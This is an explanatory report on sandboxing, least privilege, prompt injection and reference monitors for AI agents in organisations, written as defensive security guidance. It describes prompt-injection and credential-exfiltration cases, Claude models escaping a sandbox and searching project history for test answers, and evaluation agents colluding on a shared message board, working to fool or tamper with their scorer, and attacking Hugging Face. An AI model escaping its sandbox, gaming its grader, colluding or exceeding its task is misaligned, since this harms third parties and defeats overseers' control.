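# Sandboxing and security architectures for AI agents inside organisations

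## What an agent is and what security systems check

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop, using tools provided by the software around it. Organisations now let agents run commands, edit files and call business systems, often from an employee's laptop or desktop, which security staff call an endpoint. Sandboxes and the security architectures around them limit what an agent can reach and change, to contain the harm if the model makes a mistake or an attacker steers it. Most of the ideas are older than language models, and much of the vocabulary dates from the 1970s, when engineers were working out how strangers could safely share one computer.

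### One request, from the laptop outwards

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that reads structured input. The code is in a private repository, which stores a project's files and their history.

The developer types "fix this parser bug" into a program on the laptop. That program is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and context and executes its tool calls. The model usually runs on a provider's servers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the traffic between the harness and the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent.

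The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on file permissions and network access, the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's sentence. It sends the prompt to the provider, whose server runs the model on it. The model returns either a final message for the developer or a request for a tool call, for instance to print the parser's source file. The model cannot open that file itself, so the harness starts a process on the laptop to run the command, and the laptop's operating system allows or blocks that process's access to the file. The harness then appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the provider. A single request from the developer can set off hundreds of these rounds. Because Codex resends the conversation each time, any source code the agent has read also goes to the provider.

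Once the fix works, the agent opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. That code is stored on a code-hosting service, so the agent must send a network request to another company's computers, which run their own checks.

| Step | Where it runs | What decides whether it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the prompt | Harness, on the laptop | The harness's settings |
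| Choose the next action | Model, on the provider's servers | The model's output |
| Run a command, open a file | A process on the laptop | The laptop's operating system |
| Open the draft pull request | The code-hosting service | That service's permissions |

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same loop in another kind of agent, general-purpose assistants that handle email, calendars and files. Where each part runs can vary. Some organisations run the harness on a server, and some tools run at the provider, as Codex's web search does. Other tools are available to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data.

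### Principals, credentials and least privilege

The last two rows of the table are access decisions, and both start with who is asking. A principal is a person, program or device that a security system can recognise and grant rights to. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose terms are still in use, also calls it "the unit of accountability". Authentication verifies which principal is making a request, and authorisation grants a principal access to something. A credential is whatever the principal presents as proof, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token (a string that a service issues and later accepts).

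If the agent contacts the code-hosting service with the developer's token, the service authenticates the token as the developer's and looks up what the developer may do. In OpenAI's example, the agent's task covers reading the code, running tests the organisation has approved and proposing a draft change, but not putting code into production. The developer's token probably allows much more, and the service cannot detect that the task needs less access than the token grants.

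Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege addresses this mismatch. Every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because that limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary application. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that the maker of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance. An agent's job depends on what the user writes. If the user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a bug tracker, it needs only to reach that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges.

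### How an operating system decides

On Linux, every file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. The bits control reading, writing and executing, with one set of three for the owner, one for the group and one for everybody else. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the system compares the user ID of the process with the ID of the file's owner and, if they match, uses only the owner's bits. Otherwise, it uses the group's bits if the process belongs to the file's group, and the third set if it doesn't.

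Windows achieves much the same result in a different way. When someone logs on, it creates an access token that records the user's identity, groups and privileges. Microsoft's *Access tokens* states that every process running on the user's behalf has a copy. According to Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects*, the system checks access by comparing the identifiers in the token with the file's access control list, which allows or denies specific rights.

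Neither comparison considers why a process wants access. A process that opens the parser's source code has the same user ID as one that opens the developer's private login key, and both succeed. Unless someone has set up a separate account or a sandbox, the agent's commands run under the developer's account and can access whatever the developer can.

Rights of this kind are called ambient authority. A program holds them because of who started it, whether or not the task needs them. Miller, Yee and Shapiro defined the term in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is the Unix function for opening a file. The calling program names the file but presents no credential for it, and the request works or fails. They compared this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the visitor is deemed worthy.

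### The confused deputy

Ambient authority becomes dangerous when an outsider can influence how a program uses it. The standard example involves a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with a few details changed.

The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. It collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file there, so its maintainers had given it a licence to write files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler's licence covered it, so the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

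Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a flaw in each. The compiler could refuse to write output to SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received its licence. After that, the compiler had authority from both the licence and the user, and no way to specify which to use for a given file.

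Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise access to it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no rights over the billing file cannot pass one for that file.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. A coding agent is an obvious candidate because it works with the developer's rights and reads text from people who have none of them, such as a stranger who comments on a bug report. It is in a worse position than the compiler, which received the user's file name in a fixed place and treated it as a file name.

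### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model, for example by chatting with a company's support agent. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email, a bug report or the output of a tool. OpenAI's parser example includes an indirect injection, in which the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package of outside code and disable a security test. The developer has done nothing wrong and may never see these instructions.

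Developers train models to disregard such text, which helps but cannot guarantee that they will. One reason is that the model receives all its information about the task in one sequence. The harness labels each item in the prompt with a role, such as "developer" or "user", to indicate how much weight the content should have, as Bolin explains. Only training makes the model follow these labels, and Christodorescu and colleagues describe that sort of protection as probabilistic at best. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type (OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people extend with third-party add-ons) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Their study left out coding agents, but Bolin describes how Codex adds tool output to the same prompt as the developer's request.

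A second difficulty is that a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds. It learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation. If it is summarising issue 745 and finds that the issue depends on another one, it may sensibly read that too. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor information about where text came from. They compare the problem to web pages that load scripts from elsewhere. A browser can identify the address each script came from and restrict the script accordingly, but an agent has no dependable way to do the same for a sentence.

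Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. An attacker can keep trying, and can use automated search to find inputs in the remaining 1%. The researchers suspect that provable defences built on such a model may be impossible.

### Anderson's three criteria

If the model cannot be the guard, something outside it has to be. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described what such a guard would need. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them were hostile. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the rules allow. It set three criteria for the mechanism that does the checking:

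- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two criteria itself.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these criteria to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on a supervisor program for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended, which violated the second criterion. Treating the supervisor as the monitor also failed, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The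 system was not tamper-proof either, since testers had already broken into it several times.

A language model that decides whether to obey a text while reading it does badly on the same tests, because the text can change its decision and nobody can test the model completely. Ordinary code in the harness can do better, but it matters where that code runs. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who subverted that code had the same privileges as the controls.

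Even a perfect monitor enforces only the rules it has. Anderson wanted to limit each program to what its user was authorised to do. An agent that reads the developer's login key at a stranger's suggestion stays within that limit, because the developer is allowed to read the key. The rules for agents therefore have to allow less than the user's rights do.

### Where code runs and what it may do

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine typically enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model decides. OpenAI warns in its guide that an agent with a harness does not necessarily have a sandbox. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin noted in January 2026 that Codex's sandbox covered only the shell tool that Codex provides for running commands. Tools from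 MCP servers ran outside it and had to enforce their own limits.

For the parser bug, a sandbox could confine the agent's commands to the project folder and let them contact only the code-hosting service. This would stop a command from reading the login key, but it would not normally stop the agent from merging its own change, because opening a draft pull request and merging it both send requests to the same permitted address. Blocking only the merge requires a check that can recognise a merge. That check fits most naturally in the service itself, which can require a colleague's approval or reject a token without merge rights.

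The service cannot enforce its rules on the laptop, where a command run outside a sandbox could read other projects or send the source code to an unknown address. OpenAI gives the example of an agent with permission to analyse customer records, and says the policy is incomplete unless the agent's environment also restricts where the data can go.

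## Why existing security models misjudge agents

Most organisations already have user accounts, staff directories, service accounts and network gateways, and they usually fit a new agent into whichever is most convenient. Each of these systems depends on an assumption about who or what is making a request. An agent can violate that assumption while obeying every rule, and the system then approves something nobody wanted.

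### A renewal that nobody authorised

OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of a company that pays invoices. An employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices unusual details and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. Conventional software is much faster, but it applies fixed validation and payment rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent can read the invoice along with the emails about it, choose among several tools and carry on when some of the information is missing.

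A document-signing subscription then comes up for renewal. The employee recognises that renewing is a new commitment and refers the decision to someone else. The software stops because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may infer that invoice processing needs the subscription and try to pay for it.

An agent that pays a company's invoices can pass every security check and still renew a subscription that nobody at the company decided to renew. The agent has a valid credential and may call the payment service, the company allows payments to the supplier, and the amount is within the limit. But none of these checks compares the payment with the agent's task, and the renewal legally commits the company to a contract. OpenAI would limit the agent's authority to its task and require separate approval for new commitments, while still letting routine invoices through.

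The example requires no attacker and no software fault. It is hypothetical, so it can't show how often agents do such things, but OpenAI isn't the only company worried about them. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) collects the comments that companies and other groups sent to the US government on this subject in March 2026. In one, Docusign, which sells document-signing software, describes a scenario in which a $1 million renewal goes through without a checkpoint.

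### Operating-system accounts

A laptop's operating system runs an agent's commands with the rights of the person who started the agent. This is reasonable if a program does roughly what its user intends. Operating systems guard against hostile programs mostly to protect other users and the system itself, and they give people much less protection from a program they chose to run.

The assumption holds fairly well for ordinary programs because developers wrote the instructions in advance and people pick the program for a known purpose. A spreadsheet program, for example, normally has no code that searches the disk for login keys. An agent's harness is also fixed code, but it executes commands that the model composes as it goes, based on the user's request and whatever the model has read since. The user ID on a command identifies who started the agent, but not where the idea for the command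 came from.

The operating system attributes an agent's commands to the user, even when the user didn't intend them. Prompt injection can cause such commands, but they can also occur without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mentions Claude models that escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and others that looked through a project's history for the answers to a coding test. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

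Some operating systems no longer automatically give ordinary software access to everything its user can reach. Android, for example, runs each app under its own user ID. This separation also helps with agents, though an agent's permissions are harder to settle in advance than an app's.

### Human identity management

Companies organise staff accounts around employment. When someone joins, they get an account with the rights that go with the job. When they move to another team, those rights should change, and when they leave, the account should close. Identity teams call these people joiners, movers and leavers, and much of the teams' work is keeping accounts consistent with personnel records.

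The rights in such a system are broad and last for months or years, because nobody can list in advance everything an accounts clerk will need to do. The company relies on the clerk's judgement to use those rights properly. A clerk who can pay suppliers still knows that signing contracts is somebody else's job, and can ask when a case is unclear. Companies also use formal controls, such as the approval policy tied to the employee's role in OpenAI's example.

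An agent is given a task rather than a permanent role. It may start when someone types a sentence, start other agents to help, and finish a few minutes later, and none of this appears in personnel records. If it uses an employee's login, it gets all of the employee's access rights without the judgement that made such broad access acceptable. It also works at software speed, so it can repeat a mistake many times before a colleague would notice the first one.

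A company can't grant an agent rights based on its judgement, as it does with a clerk. The model may well have something like judgement, and the invoice agent might ask before renewing, but whether it asks depends on the model's output each time. OpenAI therefore advises companies to treat each agent as a separate, non-human principal, with a recorded link to the person it is working for, rather than as a workforce identity.

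Many deployments seem to fall short of this. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in and sharing access between services, told the US government that current AI practice frequently violates foundational security principles and that identity is an underexamined part of agent security. The foundation has some interest in emphasising identity, which is its own field, but the invoice example also supports its view.

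### Service accounts

Since an agent is a program, a company might instead give it a service account, which is made for programs and typically has standing rights and long-lived credentials. A nightly backup job typically uses one, and may have permission to read every database in the company. Administrators accept this because the job does the same thing each night and they can read its code to see what it does.

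A program's code often limits it more tightly than its account's permissions do. The conventional software in the invoice example stops at the renewal because its rules don't cover renewals, even though its account might have allowed the payment. If the company replaces that software with an agent and keeps the account, the permissions stay the same, so a reviewer who checks only those won't notice that the code that had prevented most uses of them is gone.

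An agent's tools can also change. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector (a link between an agent and another service) the ability to write data. A fixed program would ignore the new function until a developer wrote code to call it, but an agent may discover and use it the same day. OpenAI recommends keeping new functions switched off until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

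A shared service account also hides who the agent is working for. Suppose one agent answers questions for a whole department through an account that can read everybody's files. A junior employee could ask it for a document that only the director may open, and the file server would treat the request as authorised because it came from the service account. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the agent in the compiler's place, and it can happen by accident.

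### Gateways and zero-trust rules

Companies also check requests on their way to a service. Requests must pass through a gateway, a server that can refuse those that break its rules. Under zero trust rules, coming from inside the company's network doesn't make a request trusted, so the system checks the user, the device and the resource every time.

These checks are useful for agents, but many companies write the rules in terms of destinations, such as allowing the finance team to reach the payment service. Under such a rule, permission to reach a service also serves as permission to act in it. This is tolerable when the sender is a clerk with a known job or a program with fixed behaviour, because either will do only a few things there, but an agent could take a much wider range of actions. OpenAI points out that searching a ticket system, changing its records, sending messages from it and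 administering it carry different risks, although all involve the same service.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A proxy let traffic out only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own programming interface (API), which Cowork needed to function. An outside party disclosed a case in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, not whose account would receive the files. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. It now treats approving an address as granting access to every function available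 there.

Rules applied to one request at a time can also miss harmful combinations of permissions that are harmless individually. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email could disclose those records by email. OpenAI advises companies to test such combinations as well as single permissions.

Under zero trust, a gateway can inspect what a request would do and refuse some actions even at an approved service. For the invoice agent, though, it would need to distinguish a renewal from an ordinary bill when both may be payments of a similar size to the same supplier. It could do that only if the request included information about the agent's task, which neither a login nor a network address provides.

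### What agents share with an operating system

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tried to measure how much protection agents lack. Processors run the core of an operating system at a privileged level called ring 0 and ordinary programs at a less privileged one, ring 3. An agent's commands normally run as ordinary processes, so the title is figurative. It means that there is no comparable division inside the agent, and whatever the model outputs has the user's full authority, whether the user or a web page prompted it.

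Some researchers regard the agent itself as a kind of operating system, for three reasons. It divides the computer's resources among a main task, helper agents and background jobs. It controls access to those resources through a fixed set of tool calls. And it keeps notes, settings and schedules between sessions. Five widely used agents, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, do all three.

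The researchers took a list of 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard operating-systems textbooks and looked for an agent counterpart to each in product documentation, source code and published research. They started from textbooks because a list drawn from agents, or from known attacks on them, would leave out any mechanism that agents lack. They used Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor to decide whether a protection counted as enforced.

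| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Works much as it does in an operating system | Reading a file |
| Degraded | 26 | Present, but the model can ignore it, or an action can take another route that has no check | A limit on file locations that applies to one tool only |
| Missing | 65 | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task |
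| Mutated | 14 | Exists with a different meaning | Resuming a session, which restores text but not the state of running programs |

Li and colleagues give nine mechanisms a fifth verdict, "novel", for problems specific to agents. The four rows above already add up to 116, so these nine are also counted under another verdict. The choice of what to run next, for example, is both mutated and novel, because a model now makes it after reading text that an outsider may have written. Errors that arrive as ordinary prose are both missing and novel. Another novel problem concerns tokens, which here are not login tokens but the small pieces of text by which providers charge for a model's work. An agent that uses too many of them uses up the company's money as well as computing time, and the usual operating-system limits don't cover that spending.

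The gaps vary by area. All six mechanisms for limiting resource use are missing, as are nine of the twelve for files and five of the six for networking. In identity and privilege, none of the eight mechanisms carries over intact, and the agent has no principal of its own. Of the 11 mechanisms that carry over across all areas, seven are plain functions. The other four are protections that act at the border between the agent and the computer: sandboxing, virtual machines, separate memory for each process, and hooks, which let the harness run a check before a tool call.

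Li and colleagues attribute this to history. Operating systems have to allow for hostile programs, and they acquired their protections over about five decades, each in response to a specific threat. Agents acquired the matching functions in about three years, and their makers treated the model as a cooperative component.

Of the map's 116 verdicts, 84 rest on the researchers' analysis of how the products are designed, rather than on tests or published evidence. The researchers tested 25 mechanisms on the three coding agents and relied on published evidence for ten, three of which they also tested. The tests covered file and network access, among other things. Their results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven and changed the verdict from missing to degraded for two. The researchers calculate that if the 84 untested verdicts were wrong at the same rate, at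 least half of all the mechanisms would still be missing. The result is almost exactly half, and the error rate is a weak basis for the estimate because the 25 mechanisms were not a random sample. The researchers chose them partly because they were hard to settle from documentation. They also used a single model and ran the agents without a person present to approve actions.

The count of 65 gaps does not measure how insecure agents are, because it weights all gaps equally and covers only the inside of the agent. Erasing used memory counts as much as separating privileges. An invoice agent in a tightly closed sandbox has the same 65 gaps as one running without a sandbox on an accountant's laptop, though it can do far less damage. But closing the sandbox further would not help the agent distinguish the accountant's request from an instruction in a supplier's email. The map is better evidence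 of this limit of sandboxing than of the overall level of danger.

### What respondents told NIST

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for outside opinions on the security of AI agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

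In May, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports that respondents widely agreed that agents present new security threats and that concern about these threats is holding back adoption. They also widely agreed that the fundamental principles and practices of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

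Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, separately surveyed more than 80 of the comments and found much the same combination of views. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. But respondents also treated agents as categorically different from older software and chatbots, usually on the grounds that agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and long chains of action at machine speed.

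This survey collects the opinions of organisations that chose to respond, many of which sell related products or services. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several respondents promoted their own approach to agent identity as the foundation everyone else should use, and that the owner of whichever design NIST adopts will gain a lasting advantage. The respondents' agreement on old principles is perhaps more persuasive because vendors of new products gain little from it.

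Incident response is a concrete example of what adaptation involves. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of its incident-response guidelines as future work ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use).

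For the most capable AI systems, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits, without direction from the operator or an attacker. An unauthorised renewal could qualify if the contract were large enough. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate these systems, though it says its practices may also apply to those that deploy them. It builds on NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, applying mostly established response procedures to this new type of incident.

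### Whether agents need a new security model

Anthropic argues for using existing tools because agents may be a new category of software, but they still read files, open sockets (network connections) and start processes, and engineers have spent decades learning to control those operations. In its own products, the standard components for isolating programs proved dependable, while the parts Anthropic had built itself had flaws, including the proxy that let Cowork's files out.

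Anthropic's best evidence is an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a plausible email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt resembled routine setup instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. Training and filters meant to catch departures from the user's wishes did not help, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outside address would have prevented the leak in every run, regardless of who wrote the instruction. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing, which suggests that the failure was not specific to agents.

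OpenAI similarly expects security chiefs to be familiar with the underlying concepts, including identity and access management, zero trust and secure software development. Its remedy for the invoice agent is also familiar. Rights that last for one task apply the principle of least privilege, and companies have long wanted a second signature on large commitments. But OpenAI acknowledges that many existing frameworks and protocols are still being extended to suit agents.

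Li and colleagues criticise today's defences for mostly isolating the whole agent or vetting the add-ons it loads, without securing its internals. They also identify five problems where an operating system's defence could not be applied directly to agents, because agents lack something the defence relies on. For example, an audit log is of little use if the program being audited can rewrite it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Anthropic's argument holds for decisions about what an agent can reach. A file system or firewall can enforce a limit without any features specific to language models, and the credential exercise shows how much harm that can prevent.

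Mature security tools are weaker at judging whether an action within an agent's reach belongs to its task. Anthropic's own proxy failed at this because its rule about addresses was too broad. The company added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to the API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. Proxies are an old technique, so mature tools did solve the problem, but only after somebody noticed the flaw and wrote a narrower rule.

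Under OpenAI's principles, a narrower rule should match the agent's rights to its task, but the principles don't specify how the system learns what that task is. Developers define the task of conventional software in code, and employees can usually work out theirs from a job description and some common sense. An agent may have only a sentence from its user. The company could stop the renewal by requiring approval for every new contract, but it would have to think of contracts in advance, and an agent with many tools will meet other cases that nobody listed.

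The analysis by Li and colleagues best explains why the agent can't reliably settle the matter itself. Actions prompted by the user's request and by a stranger's text carry the same authority, and nothing inside the agent separates the two the way an operating system separates users. A sandbox restricts both kinds of action equally. Separate identities for agents would help other systems distinguish the agent from its user, but their basic design is unsettled. Anthropic asks whether an agent should be a principal in its own right or an extension of the user with the user's permissions, and thinks the answer may be a blend of the two.

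The case for an entirely new security model therefore looks weak. Even the remedies that Li and colleagues propose, such as logs that an agent can't alter and limits on its use of resources, are operating-system mechanisms moved into the harness. The older systems lack a usable description of the task, so they can limit what a mistaken agent can do but can't detect the mistake.

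## Work out what the agent can reach and how it can cause harm

A threat model describes what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what would limit the damage. OpenAI recommends that an agent's threat model connect the authorised task with the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority it can use. The threat model should also list the controls on any serious effect and the people responsible for them. Without a threat model, a company can't tell what a sandbox has to keep out of the agent's reach.

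Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. A model that rarely fails can therefore still pose a growing risk. Twelve months earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, but that level of access is now routine there.

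### Careless and malicious users

Anthropic sorts the causes of harm into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Misuse covers carelessness as well as malice. A user might ask the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, to run a destructive command they don't understand, or to do damage deliberately. In each case the user has a valid login and the agent is following instructions.

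The employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise pasted in a prompt from an email through carelessness, not malice. An outside attacker could have written that prompt, so a threat model should record who can write the text an agent receives, as well as who can enter it. The 24 leaks in 25 runs all came from the same prompt, so they show how consistently Claude followed it, but not how often employees would fall for such an email.

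The exercise also revealed that the researchers had overlooked Slack as an input. They posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The researchers then added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Models that go beyond their task

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

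OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them fully isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the vulnerability didn't allow the required attack. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

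All the agents could install software packages from a shared server, which did not keep its users' activity separate. One agent set up a message board there using only the permissions needed to install packages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined it, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate correct flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated with the flags they had. Instead, they started large joint projects to fool or tamper with the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They joined in even though they recognised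 that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The incident happened during an evaluation whose tasks involved hacking. OpenAI described one of the models as highly persistent, and the impossible tasks could be passed only by cheating. An agent that pays invoices works under very different conditions, so the incident is weak evidence of how often one would do something similar. METR's figures are also approximate. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

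The role of the package server is more relevant to ordinary companies. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but they were connected through the package server they all depended on. Agents in an office may also share a package server, a wiki or a chat system, and a threat model that covers each sandbox separately will leave out these connections.

### Outside attackers

An outside attacker can use prompt injection or attack the software around the model by conventional means. Hackers appear to have used conventional means in October 2026, when they stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

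*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives Binance's account of a cryptocurrency theft. In September, fake recruiters persuaded a software engineer to download a coding "assignment" onto a work computer, and malicious code ran while the engineer was setting it up. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and send cryptocurrency. One of these computers held a token for deploying containers (packaged programs). On 29 October, the attackers used credentials stolen from that computer to deploy a container from the other engineer's computer and start the theft. Five wallets sent out about 233 million XRP in four minutes.

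The AI tool apparently let the attackers get from an ordinary engineer to the wallet team. This mattered because only a limited number of engineers have direct access to the wallets, according to a person quoted in Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

Neither Muncaster nor Reuters reports what rights the tool had, or whether it was an agent that chose its own actions. Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, later said that overly broad access granted while the company was introducing internal AI tools may have been linked to the theft. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on a Yahoo Finance report, adds that the final technical cause was still unknown in late November.

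The tool may have been able to run commands on other employees' computers. Or the attackers may have used it to deliver something that those computers then ran, in which case the flaw was misplaced trust in the tool rather than excessive rights. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation. The theft itself relied on stolen credentials and didn't require AI.

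### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing deployments. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Its blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have taken effect. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required.

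OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It has a broad reachable surface because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. If the company then requires an employee to approve each message, the agent can still read those records and write drafts, but it can no longer send a message by itself.

Requiring approval for an agent's messages does not stop it from sending data out in other ways. If the agent can also search the web, for example, it could put a customer's details into a search query. The worst it could do alone would then be to disclose customer data, rather than write a bad draft. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what such an agent can read and what it can send.

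The blast radius is usually wider than the maximum completed effect because it includes harm that the agent could not complete alone but that the controls do not prevent. For example, a hurried employee might approve a message that contains another customer's details. The blast radius also includes many small errors that add up to a large one.

An action can be serious even if it changes nothing in a system. Reading a file leaves it intact but can lead to disclosure of its contents, which nobody can reliably undo. A wrong edit to a document with a saved history may matter much less. OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards.

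### The parser bug, worked through

In OpenAI's parser example, the agent's task ends with a draft pull request, but the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

Besides the developer's request, the agent reads the output of every command it runs, as well as source files, comments and documentation that may come from anyone whose changes the project has accepted. Some inputs affect the harness without passing through the model. Claude Code used to load a project's settings at start-up, before the developer had confirmed that they trusted the folder, so commands that a stranger had put in those settings could run without the developer's consent. Anthropic received reports of three such flaws and fixed them by loading the settings only after the developer confirms trust.

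Without a sandbox, the agent can use everything the developer's account can reach, including the private login key, and it may also have the developer's token for the code-hosting service. The table shows what the agent could do with this access if it followed the planted text or if the package were malicious.

| Action | Right it uses | Possible effect | Independent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the package on the laptop | Developer's account and network connection | A stranger's code runs and can read the login key | A sandbox that excludes the key; a package server that offers only approved packages |
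| Add the package to the project | Write access to the project folder | The package becomes part of the company's product | A rule at the code-hosting service that rejects unapproved packages |
| Disable the security test | Write access to the project folder | Later flaws go unnoticed | A required test that the agent cannot edit |
| Merge the change | Developer's token | Harmful code enters the shared code without review | A token without merge rights |
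| Send source code to an unknown address | Network connection | The company loses control of its code | Egress control, which limits where data may go |

A limit is independent if it holds even when the model follows every planted instruction. An instruction in the prompt never to add packages is not independent, and OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. A security test stored in the project folder is not independent either, because the agent can edit it along with the rest of the code.

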